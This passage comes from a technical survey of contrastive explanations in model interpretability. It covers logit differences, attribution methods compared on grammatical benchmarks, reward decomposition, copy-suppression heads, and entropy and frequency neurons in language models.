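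Robot-control models often have no list of actions to compare. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, that turn camera images and a written instruction into continuous movements. They changed the instruction, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and then restored the original activations one layer at a time. They measured the error relative to the movement in a human demonstration of the original task.

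Reversing the directions strongly affected both models. In GR00T, the effect was concentrated in early layers that bring in information from the instruction and images, while in π0.5 it was spread across the earliest layers and some later ones. But this experiment compares two instructions, with no rival action. A robot that reached for the right-hand plate and one that moved aimlessly could have the same error. As Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge, the results show where language affects the movement, not whether the model interprets that language correctly. Subtracting the error relative to a left-hand movement from the error relative to a right-hand one would come closer to a logit difference.

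### Discounting changes that affect every action

Researchers had already encountered the problem of shared effects when explaining agents' decisions by their inputs. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess position in which White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every white move much worse. Earlier methods marked the queen as important because they measured the change in the position's value or in the chosen move's value.

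Their method, SARFA, removes one piece at a time and asks the chess engine to evaluate every move again. It turns these values into shares with a softmax and records the fall in the chosen move's share, $\Delta p$. Removing the queen lowers all the values about equally, so $\Delta p$ is close to zero. SARFA then compares the shares of the remaining moves before and after the removal. If $D$ is the KL divergence between them, the piece's score is

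$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

This is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, so a piece scores low if either is low. Puri and colleagues use $K$ to discount pieces that mainly affect other moves.

The formula also works for the earlier example with components A, B and C if we delete a component instead of removing a piece. A scores 0 because deleting it changes no probability. Deleting either B or C lowers forward's probability by 0.319, and each scores 0.448. A component whose deletion caused the same fall without changing the balance between left and right would score 0.483, so the discount for changing that balance is small here.

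The discount can lower the score of a feature that explains why the model chose one action over a specific alternative. In the same chess position, removing Black's pawn on c6 makes moving the bishop to b4 more attractive but doesn't affect the value of moving it to b6. SARFA therefore gives the pawn a low score, even though the pawn is a good explanation of why White chose b6 over b4. SARFA compares the chosen move with all the others together, so an analyst interested in b4 would need to compare the two moves directly.

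Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players, who each saw 15 puzzles. Players solved 72.41 percent of the puzzles with SARFA's maps and 56.67 percent with no map. Two older kinds of map lowered the success rate to 40.84 and 24.60 percent, although Puri and colleagues describe the second kind as marginally better than no map. The experiment is good evidence that SARFA points people towards useful pieces. It doesn't show that the engine relied on those pieces, since a map could help a player by highlighting the tactic.

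### Dividing the difference in expected reward

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), name the alternative explicitly. Their agents learn a separate prediction for each kind of reward, such as the fuel cost or the penalty for crashing. The predictions add up to the action's Q-value, which is the total future reward the agent expects from taking it. To explain why the agent prefers action $a_1$ to $a_2$ in state $s$, they subtract the predictions for each kind of reward $c$:

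$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

These differences add across pairs of actions as preference directions do. But they divide the decision among kinds of reward, so they don't identify the heads or neurons that produced the predictions.

When there are many kinds of reward, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose the differences are 5, 3, 1, −4 and −2. The disadvantages total 6, so the advantages of 5 and 3, which total 8, are enough, and the 1 can be left out. An analyst could shorten a long list of contrastive contributions from heads in the same way.

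One of the researchers' agents landed a simulated spacecraft. They compared firing the main engine with doing nothing when the spacecraft was near the landing pad. They expected the crash penalty to matter most, but the agent's preference came almost entirely from rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad, which the designers had added to help it learn. The total Q-values would not have revealed this.

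The explanation also depends on how the agent learns its predictions. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested HRA, a method that trains the prediction for each kind of reward as if the agent were maximizing only that kind. In a small gridworld, the HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The differences showed that it expected to collect gold elsewhere if it didn't end the game by taking the treasure. They correctly explained its preference, but the agent never went for the gold. The predictions came close to the true values with a method that trained all of them on the action the agent would actually take next.

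## Measured effects of changing the comparison

In the invented examples above, changing the comparison could move all the credit from one component to another. In studies of trained models, the comparison often matters for language models, which choose among thousands of tokens, but much less for some classifiers with only a few labels. Most of these studies rank input words rather than heads, layers or neurons, so they are only indirect evidence about components.

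### Checking explanations against grammar

Yin and Neubig ran the first such test on language models, starting with three ordinary ways of crediting input words. The gradient norm measures how strongly a token's score reacts to small changes in a word's embedding. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, so a word can count for or against the token. Erasure replaces the embedding with zeros and records how much the score changes. The contrastive versions apply the same calculations to the difference between two tokens' scores.

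To check the results, they used 11 sets of sentence pairs from BLiMP, a collection of English sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is what rules out "herself". An explanation of why the model preferred "themselves" to "herself" should therefore rank "teenagers" highly. It scores 1 if the clue ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if it ranks third, and so on. The average scores across the 11 sets were:

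| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random ranking | 0.57 | | 0.57 | |

The contrastive versions did better on average than the ordinary ones, but the ordinary ones were a weak baseline, barely better than random. In GPT-2, the advantage also varied with the clue's distance from the predicted word. The contrastive version did better in all 21 comparisons on the seven sets where the clue was typically two or more tokens back, but in only 2 of 12 on the four sets where the clue usually came immediately before the predicted word.

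On one set of sentences such as "Phillip was lifting this mouse", ordinary gradient × input scored 0.98 and the contrastive version 0.60. The position of the clue may explain the gap. The word that rules out "mice" is "this", the last word before the prediction. Ordinary methods tend to give the last word most of the credit whether or not it is the clue, so they can pick out "this" just because it comes last.

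The results for GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters, were less consistent. The contrastive versions did better in only 18 of 33 comparisons, and most of the benefit came from erasure. Contrastive gradient × input did worse than the non-contrastive version on 8 of the 11 sets.

The test's design also favours contrastive methods, because the clues are the words that distinguish the two options. An ordinary explanation of "themselves" has to cover everything that made the word likely, including whatever made a pronoun likely. Grammar determines which word should matter, but the model may have used a different one.

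### Whether people can predict the model's choice

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the explanations help people. Ten graduate students in machine learning read the beginning of a sentence and guessed which of two words GPT-2 had rated more likely. The 20 word pairs were easy to confuse, such as "son" and "brother". The model had preferred the correct word in half of the sentences, so participants couldn't do well just by picking the correct word.

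| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Switching to a contrastive explanation raised participants' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, or 12 more correct guesses in 800. The p-value was 0.050, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the model was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most valuable, participants did little better than chance with any explanation. Participants rated contrastive erasure useful far more often than ordinary erasure, but their accuracy improved much less than their ratings.

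### Alternatives that give similar explanations

Yin and Neubig examined whether the choice of alternative word changes the explanation, such as whether comparing "he" with "her" gives a different answer from comparing it with "she". They compared common words with 10,000 alternatives each, using 500 sentences per word, then clustered the alternatives that produced similar explanations.

One group of alternatives to "he" consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". Any of these would give roughly the same explanation, in which male names and words such as "his" support "he". Male names formed a separate group. When the alternative was a name such as "James", an earlier mention of that name supported "he", presumably because a writer who has just named someone tends to continue with a pronoun.

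A clustering algorithm will find groups in any data, so the existence of groups is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence that these groups often followed grammatical distinctions that the model's embeddings did not. For example, the words with embeddings closest to "she" included "he", "they" and "it". Yin and Neubig illustrate the groups with selected examples and don't measure how sharply the groups differ. Still, the examples suggest that the kind of word an analyst chooses for comparison matters more than the exact word.

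In one of their translation examples, a model translated "your" into French as the formal "votre". The ordinary explanation highlighted only English words, which don't show how formal the translation should be. Comparing "votre" with the informal "ton" highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", the formal French words that the model had already written.

### Keeping the comparison and changing the method

Ferrando and colleagues used most of the same grammatical tests but made every method contrastive. Their results show how much the choice of method matters once the two tokens are fixed, but not whether contrastive explanations are better than ordinary ones.

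"Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions" adds two methods that divide the logit difference directly. Logit gives each word all the credit for the vectors at its position, while ALTI-Logit uses the estimates described earlier to share that credit with other words. The paper leaves out two of the BLiMP sets because their sentences often contained two clues to the verb's number. In "Many people have", for example, both "many" and "people" show that the verb should be plural.

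Some of their scores for GPT-2 small, on the same scale as before, were:

| Test | Average distance to the clue, in tokens | Gradient × input | Gradient norm | Erasure | Logit | ALTI-Logit | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement with a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.363 | 0.617 | 0.557 | 0.802 | 0.949 | 0.488 |
| Verb agreement over a long gap | 16.4 | 0.222 | 0.433 | 0.371 | 0.454 | 0.566 | 0.249 |
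| Indirect object ("Mary" or "John") | 14.9 | 0.111 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.245 |
| "Also" or "ever" after "even" | 3.2 | 0.495 | 0.785 | 0.663 | 0.445 | 0.417 | 0.599 |

On the indirect-object test, scores for the same comparison ranged from 0.111 to 1 across attribution methods, a spread far larger than the average gain from making any of Yin and Neubig's methods contrastive. A well-chosen alternative thus does little good if the attribution method is poor. In the last row, both of the new methods scored below random, so dividing the logit difference directly isn't always better.

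ALTI-Logit did especially well on subject-verb agreement, where the subject can be far from the verb. In "A report about the Impressionists has", the noun nearest the verb is plural, but the subject is "report". Sharing the credit among words seems to help over such distances.

Ferrando and colleagues also studied individual neurons. One raised the logits of singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that", and another did the reverse after "these" or "those". A third favoured singular verbs on two agreement datasets, which suggests that a component's credit can carry over between datasets when the comparison stays the same.

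### One clue against different labels

For their measurements in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) kept the clue and the chosen label fixed and changed only the alternative label.

Their method keeps only the part of a classifier's final vector $h$ that separates two labels. If $d$ is the chosen label's output vector minus the alternative's, the new vector is

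$$h' = \frac{d\cdot h}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

They then remove a clue from the input or from the model's internal vector and measure the change in

$$\frac{p_a}{p_a+p_b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_a-z_b)}}$$

This measure is the probability of the chosen label when only the two labels are considered. It depends only on the logit difference, which the projection leaves unchanged because $d\cdot h' = d\cdot h$, so it is the same for the original and projected vectors.

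The first experiment used a RoBERTa model that decides whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Such models often predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. Removing information about this overlap lowered the probability of entailment, calculated between only two labels, by 0.433 when the other label was neutral but by only 0.006 when it was contradiction. The overlap therefore explained the model's preference for entailment over neutral, but almost none of its preference for entailment over contradiction.

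One experiment used a classifier trained to identify people's professions, out of 27, from short biographies. Hiding names and pronouns lowered the probability of "paralegal" relative to "attorney" by an average of 10.5 percentage points, but relative to "composer" by only 0.02 points. In the training data, 9 percent of the paralegals and 62 percent of the attorneys were men, so the model appears to have used gender to distinguish these two similar jobs.

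Changing the alternative could reverse the sign of an effect. When the model predicted "physician", names and pronouns favoured "physician" over "professor" by 0.6 points but favoured "nurse" over "physician" by 0.3 points. These effects are small averages over many biographies, but they show that the answer to a question such as "Did the name help?" may depend on the alternative.

The method of removing gender also affected the result. Erasing gender information from the model's final vector changed the two-way probability of "paralegal" against "attorney" by 80 points instead of 10.5. Other words in a biography can also reveal gender, which may explain part of the gap.

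Jacovi and colleagues also present several model errors and look for the single most important word or phrase in each. The ordinary explanation usually agreed with one of the contrastive ones, most often the one that used the correct label as the alternative. They suggest that an ordinary explanation may contain a hidden comparison. If so, the explanation can still be good, but a reader can't tell which alternative it rules out.

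### Classifiers where the comparison changes little

The best evidence against a large effect comes from Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*. They trained three families of models, in three sizes each, to classify short texts. They used rank correlation to measure how closely contrastive and ordinary explanations agreed on the importance of the words, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

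| Dataset | Labels | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of medical workers | 5 | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| Articles about animals | 8 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.70 to 0.86 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

On two further datasets, where RoBERTa only had to classify texts as positive or negative, the correlation was above 0.99. For some classifiers, then, ignoring the alternative makes almost no difference.

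Two contrastive rankings can each agree closely with the ordinary ranking without agreeing closely with each other. If each has a correlation of 0.9 with the ordinary ranking, the correlation between them could be as low as 0.62. If each has a correlation of 0.75, it could be as low as 0.125. The actual correlation may be much higher in practice.

A correlation over all the words can also hide a change in the top-ranked words. In one biography of a nurse, RoBERTa's ordinary explanation ranked "worked" first, while the contrastive one ranked "abortion" first. Eberle and colleagues picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such changes are.

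They also asked people to mark the words that explained a person's occupation in 100 of the medical biographies. Some annotators explained why the person was, say, a surgeon, and others why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. Annotators given the second question marked about half as many words, an average of 4 instead of 8. But annotators who answered different questions agreed with each other about as well as those who answered the same one. The models' contrastive and ordinary explanations also matched the human choices about equally well.

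Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain things contrastively. But the instructions for the ordinary question listed all five occupations, so those annotators may have been explaining why the person was a surgeon rather than one of the other four. The experiment shows that naming a single alternative changed little when people already had a short list of alternatives. It is weaker evidence about how people explain a choice without such a list.

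### Few labels and large vocabularies

Eberle and colleagues suggest that contrastive explanations are most useful for models that generate text, and that classifiers have too few labels for contrastive and non-contrastive explanations to differ much. The arithmetic of training supports this, most clearly with only two labels.

With two labels, any increase in one probability is an equal decrease in the other. Each training step therefore moves the two output vectors by equal amounts in opposite directions. This is true even with Adam, which can break the balance when there are more outputs. Apart from small random starting values, one logit ends up as the negative of the other, so

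$$z_1 - z_2 \approx z_1 - (-z_1) = 2z_1$$

The contrastive explanation then doubles every word's credit and leaves the ranking unchanged.

With more labels, an ordinary explanation is close to a comparison with the average label if training keeps the average logit near zero. Piland and colleagues' heatmaps suggested that this is often the case in image classifiers. With five labels, the average contains only four nonzero comparisons, one for each rival. With GPT-2's vocabulary, it contains 50,256, so it can reveal very little about any particular rival.

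The overall level of the logits is also a bigger problem in language models. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that GPT-2's raw logit for the target token is around −100, and most of that is an arbitrary offset. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up exactly the number it starts with, so starting from the raw logit would mostly explain the offset. The paper therefore subtracts the vocabulary's average logit, or uses a logit difference when there is a natural alternative token.

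Factors other than the number of options must also affect the correlations. In Eberle and colleagues' study, RoBERTa and GPT-2 had the same labels and the same kind of output layer, but their correlations differed considerably. RoBERTa's correlations were also higher with eight animal classes than with five medical occupations. Confidence is one relevant factor, since the two kinds of explanation agreed more closely when the model was surer of its answer. RoBERTa's accuracy was about 98 percent on the animals and 88 percent on the biographies.

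T5 fits the account better. It had the lowest correlations on most of the tests, and it was the only one of the three that produced its label as text from a full vocabulary. But it also differs from the other two in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary size.

### One token, three scores

An analyst can change the comparison without naming an alternative, for example by attributing a token's log-probability instead of its raw logit. The raw logit involves no comparison, while the log-probability compares the token with all the others, weighted by their probabilities. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured how much this choice affects the ranking of prompt tokens.

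The experiment used OLMoE, a small open model, and 120 questions from a public dataset. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to attribute a score to the tokens. The method starts from all-zero embeddings, moves towards the real ones in small steps, and adds up the gradients along the way. Only the choice of score changed between runs.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Share of the top five tokens in common |
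|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The first row is the most relevant here. The token being explained was the same in both cases, but comparing it with every token instead of using no comparison changed about two of the top five prompt tokens.

The last row has the lowest correlation in the table because of how Integrated Gradients weights its steps, not because the alternatives changed. A probability and its logarithm involve the same alternatives. At any single step, the two gradients differ only by a factor of $p$, the token's probability at that step. This factor is the same for every prompt token, so it wouldn't change the ranking. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients over many steps, and using the probability gives more weight to steps where the token is already likely.

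Numerical error may also have contributed. The credits from Integrated Gradients should add up to the total change in the score, but in a separate test on 60 of the questions, the median gap was still 47 percent with 200 steps. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many "expert" blocks, and its choice of experts can change abruptly along the path. Deleting the top-ranked tokens did affect the score more than deleting random ones for 91 percent of the answer tokens, so the rankings weren't just noise. It would help to know how much a ranking changes when only the number of steps changes.

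How the method treats the words the model has already written in its answer mattered about as much as the score. By default, the method credits those words as well as the prompt. When Nguyen held them fixed and credited only the prompt, the new ranking of prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the default ranking. Two analysts who choose the same alternative can therefore get different rankings if they treat the model's earlier output differently.

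### How little is known about components

No published study seems to have ranked one model's heads, layers or features under several comparison tokens and measured how well the rankings agree. Recent studies of components usually use only one comparison. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) looks for components that write along the direction separating two answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome". *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) ranks heads by how much they add to a wrong plus or minus sign's lead over the correct one in mathematical answers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) computes contrastive scores for components, but it compares prompts instead of alternative tokens.

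Comparing separate studies gives a hint of how changing the comparison affects which components are identified. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) used prompts that contradict a fact GPT-2 small has learned, and compared the word given in the prompt with the true answer. Heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10 strongly favoured the word in the prompt, while 10.7 and 11.10 favoured the true answer. Five of these six heads are the name movers and negative name movers that Wang and colleagues found by comparing "Mary" with "John".

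So a head can stay important when both the task and the comparison change. But both tasks depend on copying a word from the prompt, which is what the name movers do, so this overlap is easier to explain than it would be for unrelated tasks.

There is more evidence about how the choice of metric affects activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different combinations of method and metric yield different incomplete sets of attention heads on the indirect-object task.

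For direct contributions, the missing measurement would take little compute, because each new alternative requires only one more dot product per component. A researcher could rank GPT-2's heads against each of the ten most likely alternatives on thousands of prompts and report how often the top head changes.

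## What a comparison of two actions leaves out

Comparing "Mary" with "John" gives no credit to components that raise the scores of both names equally, because their effects cancel out. GPT-2 needs such components, since "John gave a drink to" could also continue with "the" or "a". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe these components as a separate circuit that works out whether the next token is a name. They count the cancellation as an advantage for studying how the model tells the two people apart, but it is a drawback for explaining why the model wrote "Mary" at all.

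Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of every name and nothing to any other word. On the tutorial prompt described earlier, "Mary" was about 15 times as likely as "the". Without the head's direct contribution, "the" would be more likely than "Mary", but "Mary" would still be about 16 times as likely as "John".

The remedy is to add a comparison with a token from outside the pair. A convenient way to do this is to split the lead of "Mary" over "the" in two:

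$$z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{the}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}\right) + \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{\text{Mary}} + z_{\text{John}}\right) - z_{\text{the}}\right]$$

The first term is half the usual logit difference, and the bracket is the two names' average logit minus the logit of "the". Adding the same amount to all three logits changes neither. Each component then gets one number for choosing between the names and another for choosing a name over "the", which are 0 and 3 for the head above.

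The choice of prompts can also hide components. In activation patching, a researcher copies a component's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that deal with the person, but not components that make the answer a country, because those do the same thing on both prompts. An experiment that measures "Germany" minus "America" on these prompts would also miss the country components because the subtraction cancels what they add equally to both answers.

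Other metrics register shared support but have their own problems. The log-probability of "Mary" rises whether a component favours both names or only "Mary", so it doesn't separate the two cases. It also barely changes once "Mary" is nearly certain. Probabilities are even harder to divide among components. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, but recommend computing several, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run.

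### Promoting one option or suppressing the other

A logit difference can rise because the first option's logit rose or because the second's fell. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a particular danger in patching experiments, where the altered prompt usually makes the wrong answer likely. A patch that damages the model pushes its output towards a uniform distribution, which makes the wrong answer less likely and so increases the difference. The patched component then appears to support the right answer. They suggest checking the logit or log-probability of each answer separately.

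The separate logits can't be used to tell whether a component's direct contribution promotes one action or suppresses the other. Suppose a component adds 2 to the lead of forward over left. It might add 2 to forward and 0 to left, or 0 to forward and −2 to left, or 5 to forward and 3 to left. The first looks like promotion, the second like suppression, and the third like support for both. But they differ only by a number added to both logits, and an engineer could convert one into another by shifting the unembedding. If the agent had only these two actions, all three would have the same effect on its behaviour, and there would be no fact about which description was right.

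A third action provides a reference point for telling whether a component promotes one action or suppresses another. In the three-action example, component C adds 0.5 to forward, −1.5 to left and 0.5 to right. Relative to right, it leaves forward unchanged and lowers left by 2.0. Adding the same amount to all three contributions would not change these differences, so C suppresses left. By the same reasoning, B suppresses right. Neither component promotes forward over both alternatives, even though both make positive raw contributions to it.

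The distinction has consequences for the agent. The table compares deleting C with deleting an invented component that adds 2 to forward and nothing to the other two actions:

| Deleted | Forward | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| C, which suppresses left | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |
| A component that promotes forward | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Both components contribute 2 to the difference between forward and left, but removing C makes forward and right each lose about 40 percent of their probability to left. Removing the other component makes forward lose probability to both left and right.

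Whether a head in a language model promotes or suppresses a token can depend on the reference. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit for "Mary", 1 to the logit for "John", 2 to that of every other name and 0 to everything else. It promotes "Mary" and suppresses "John" relative to other names, but promotes both relative to "the". An analyst who says that a head suppresses a token should therefore state the reference, and preferably check more than one.

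### Recalling a fact or refusing to copy

This ambiguity matters in research on how models handle a prompt that contradicts what they have learned. An earlier study by Ortu and colleagues gave models a false statement, such as one saying that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then began the same sentence again. The model could copy "Indonesian" or answer "English". In GPT-2, heads 10.7 and 11.10 favour the true answer. They might recall the fact, suppress answers that contradict what the model has learned, or suppress all copying.

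Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tried to distinguish the last two possibilities. They used 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 and another 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model. Each model could answer its prompts correctly when the false statement was absent. Following Ortu and colleagues, they multiplied the chosen heads' attention to the false word by a factor α, where α = 1 leaves the model unchanged.

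| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers from GPT-2, out of 10,000 | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |

Strengthening these heads up to a point makes GPT-2 give the true answer far more often. When Campregher and colleagues instead strengthened random heads in the same layers, with α up to 10, GPT-2 mostly kept copying the false word. The credited heads clearly affect the competition, but they would under either explanation.

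The more informative test replaced the false word in the prompt with the true one, so that copying gave the right answer. Heads that target only false answers should not reduce accuracy here, but the models' accuracy fell as α rose. GPT-2's accuracy fell below 90 percent at an α of 5 and below 70 percent at 10. Pythia's also fell below 70 percent at 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress copying in general.

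A second test examined where the true answers came from. In 62.3 percent of GPT-2's prompts, the subject already contained the answer, as "Microsoft Office" contains the name of its maker. At an α of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71 percent of these prompts but on only 23 percent of the rest, where it gave neither the true nor the false answer 45 percent of the time. Weakening the false word led GPT-2 to give the true answer mainly when another part of the prompt supplied it. The gap was much smaller in Pythia, where strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers on prompts without such a hint from about 30 to about 40 percent.

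The effect of the prompts' wording also fits copy suppression. When both sentences had the same structure, GPT-2 copied more and needed a larger α. Introducing the subject separately in only the first sentence (as in "Consider Australia. Its official language is...") raised the number of true answers from 412 to 2,186 with the heads unchanged. With the same wording and an α of 5, the number rose to 7,651.

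The evidence against selective suppression of falsehoods is fairly strong, but multiplying attention by 10 takes a head well outside its normal range, so some of the fall in right answers could be due to damage. The results for random heads are evidence against this in GPT-2, but Campregher and colleagues describe that control only for prompts with the false word. A more direct check would compare both answers with a third language that isn't in the prompt, such as French. If a head lowers "Indonesian" relative to "French" but leaves "English" unchanged relative to "French", it suppresses the copied word without promoting the fact.

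Averaging over different kinds of fact completely hid the effects of other heads. In Pythia, head 24.5 contributed an average of 0.03 to the false answer's lead, with a standard deviation of 0.78. It raised that lead when the answers were locations and lowered it when they were languages. Head 18.10's contribution also changed sign between categories and averaged 0.00.

### Neurons that change confidence

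Some neurons affect every comparison but contribute little to any of them directly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer. These neurons add almost the same amount to every token's logit, even though their unusually large output vectors suggest they are important.

Entropy neurons work through the normalisation scale $\sigma$. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, but about a dozen of them have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these dimensions, which Stolfo and colleagues call an effective null space. Their output still makes the residual stream larger, so $\sigma$ rises and the model divides everything else by a bigger number. If $\sigma$ doubled in the three-action example, the gaps of 2 between forward and the other actions would shrink to 1.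 The probability of forward would fall from 0.787 to 0.576, but forward would still rank first.

The usual procedure freezes $\sigma$ at its recorded value, so it counts only the tiny direct contributions of these neurons. To measure what it leaves out, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once with $\sigma$ free to change and once with $\sigma$ fixed. In GPT-2 small, the two effects on the model's loss were about the same for 100 random neurons but differed substantially for the six entropy neurons. Changes in $\sigma$ accounted for around 80 percent of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma.

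One of the six, neuron 11.2378, is especially active when a passage repeats and the model can predict it with confidence. Stopping its activation from rising above its earlier average cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70 percent. The neuron seems to act as a hedge, making correct predictions slightly worse but preventing large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

Later work supports the role of $\sigma$. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) gradually replaced the normalisation in GPT-2 models with fixed scaling while training them further. In the altered GPT-2 Medium, removing the three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss. The altered model was also overconfident, and its average entropy was 2.53, down from 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the neurons' loss of effect explains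 only part of this overconfidence.

They also found that, for attention heads in the original GPT-2 small, freezing $\sigma$ made direct logit attribution differ from the true direct effect by an average of 49 percent of that effect's size. In the version without normalisation, the error was zero. These figures are for the correct token's own logit. The error could be smaller for a logit difference, because a change in $\sigma$ rescales the whole logit, including any offset that all tokens share, and that offset cancels in the difference.

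Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, found that entropy neurons also operate when larger models answer questions from supplied documents. Heads that copy from the document made correct answers more likely and reduced entropy, but they also activated entropy neurons, which raised it. Replacing the activations of 30 entropy neurons with their averages lowered entropy, while doing the same to 50 random neurons in the same layer changed almost nothing. A copying head can thus support an answer directly while making the model less sure of it through the entropy neurons, and a table of contributions with $\sigma$ frozen would show only the direct support. Entropy neurons don't explain every difference in confidence, though. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after post-training, although the two versions differ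 in confidence.

### When the null space is not null

A pure change of scale can't alter which token ranks first, unless the model adds constants after dividing by $\sigma$. But removing entropy neurons does sometimes change the answer. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, used prompts that contradict a learned fact, much like those above. When they removed 12 neurons from Phi-1.5, the model switched to copying the prompt in 2.5 percent of the cases where it had given neither the learned answer nor the one in the prompt, compared with 0.3 percent when they removed random neurons. In Llama-3-8B the figure was 6.2 percent.

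Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm and adds no constants, so rescaling alone can't explain its switches. The neurons' small direct contributions must have changed some close decisions.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) offers a reason why a nearly null direction in the residual stream, one with little effect on the logits across the whole vocabulary, can still matter for prediction. Almost every pair of tokens in the vocabulary consists of words that the model would never write at a given point. After "She poured the milk into the", prediction depends mainly on the gap between the logits of words such as "cup" and "glass". A nearly null direction could change that gap while barely affecting the other logits.

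Xu tested ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models by changing the final residual stream within the 5 percent of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. These directions carried a large share of the difference between the two most likely tokens. The extra effect on the loss was concentrated in a minority of texts. Xu's 5 percent is a wider region than the one Stolfo and colleagues studied in GPT-2, so the result doesn't overturn their account, but it means an analyst should compute a neuron's contribution to the particular difference being studied and not assume it is zero because the neuron has little effect on the average token.

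### Neurons that follow word frequency

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text. If such a neuron adds $k \log f_a$ to a token with frequency $f_a$, apart from a shared constant, its contribution to a logit difference is

$$k\log f_a - k\log f_b = k\log\frac{f_a}{f_b}$$

The neuron's contribution is zero when the two tokens are equally common, however active the neuron is. If $k$ is 0.1 and the chosen token is 1,000 times as common as the alternative, the contribution is about 0.69, enough to double the odds. The same neuron can therefore matter or contribute nothing for the same prompt, depending on which alternative is used.

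Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M favours rare tokens, yet it makes the model's overall predictions more like the frequencies of words in ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model otherwise predicts common words more often than they occur. Comparing a common word with a rare one would show that the neuron works against the common word, but not that it corrects a general bias towards common words.

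Rare alternatives may depend on neurons that common ones don't. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) replaced the activations of neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models with their averages, one neuron at a time. About 1 percent of the neurons had an outsized effect on the loss for rare tokens, and no comparable group stood out for common tokens. Because the experiment measured loss, the results don't show how much these neurons would add to any particular logit difference.

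### Signs of a badly chosen alternative

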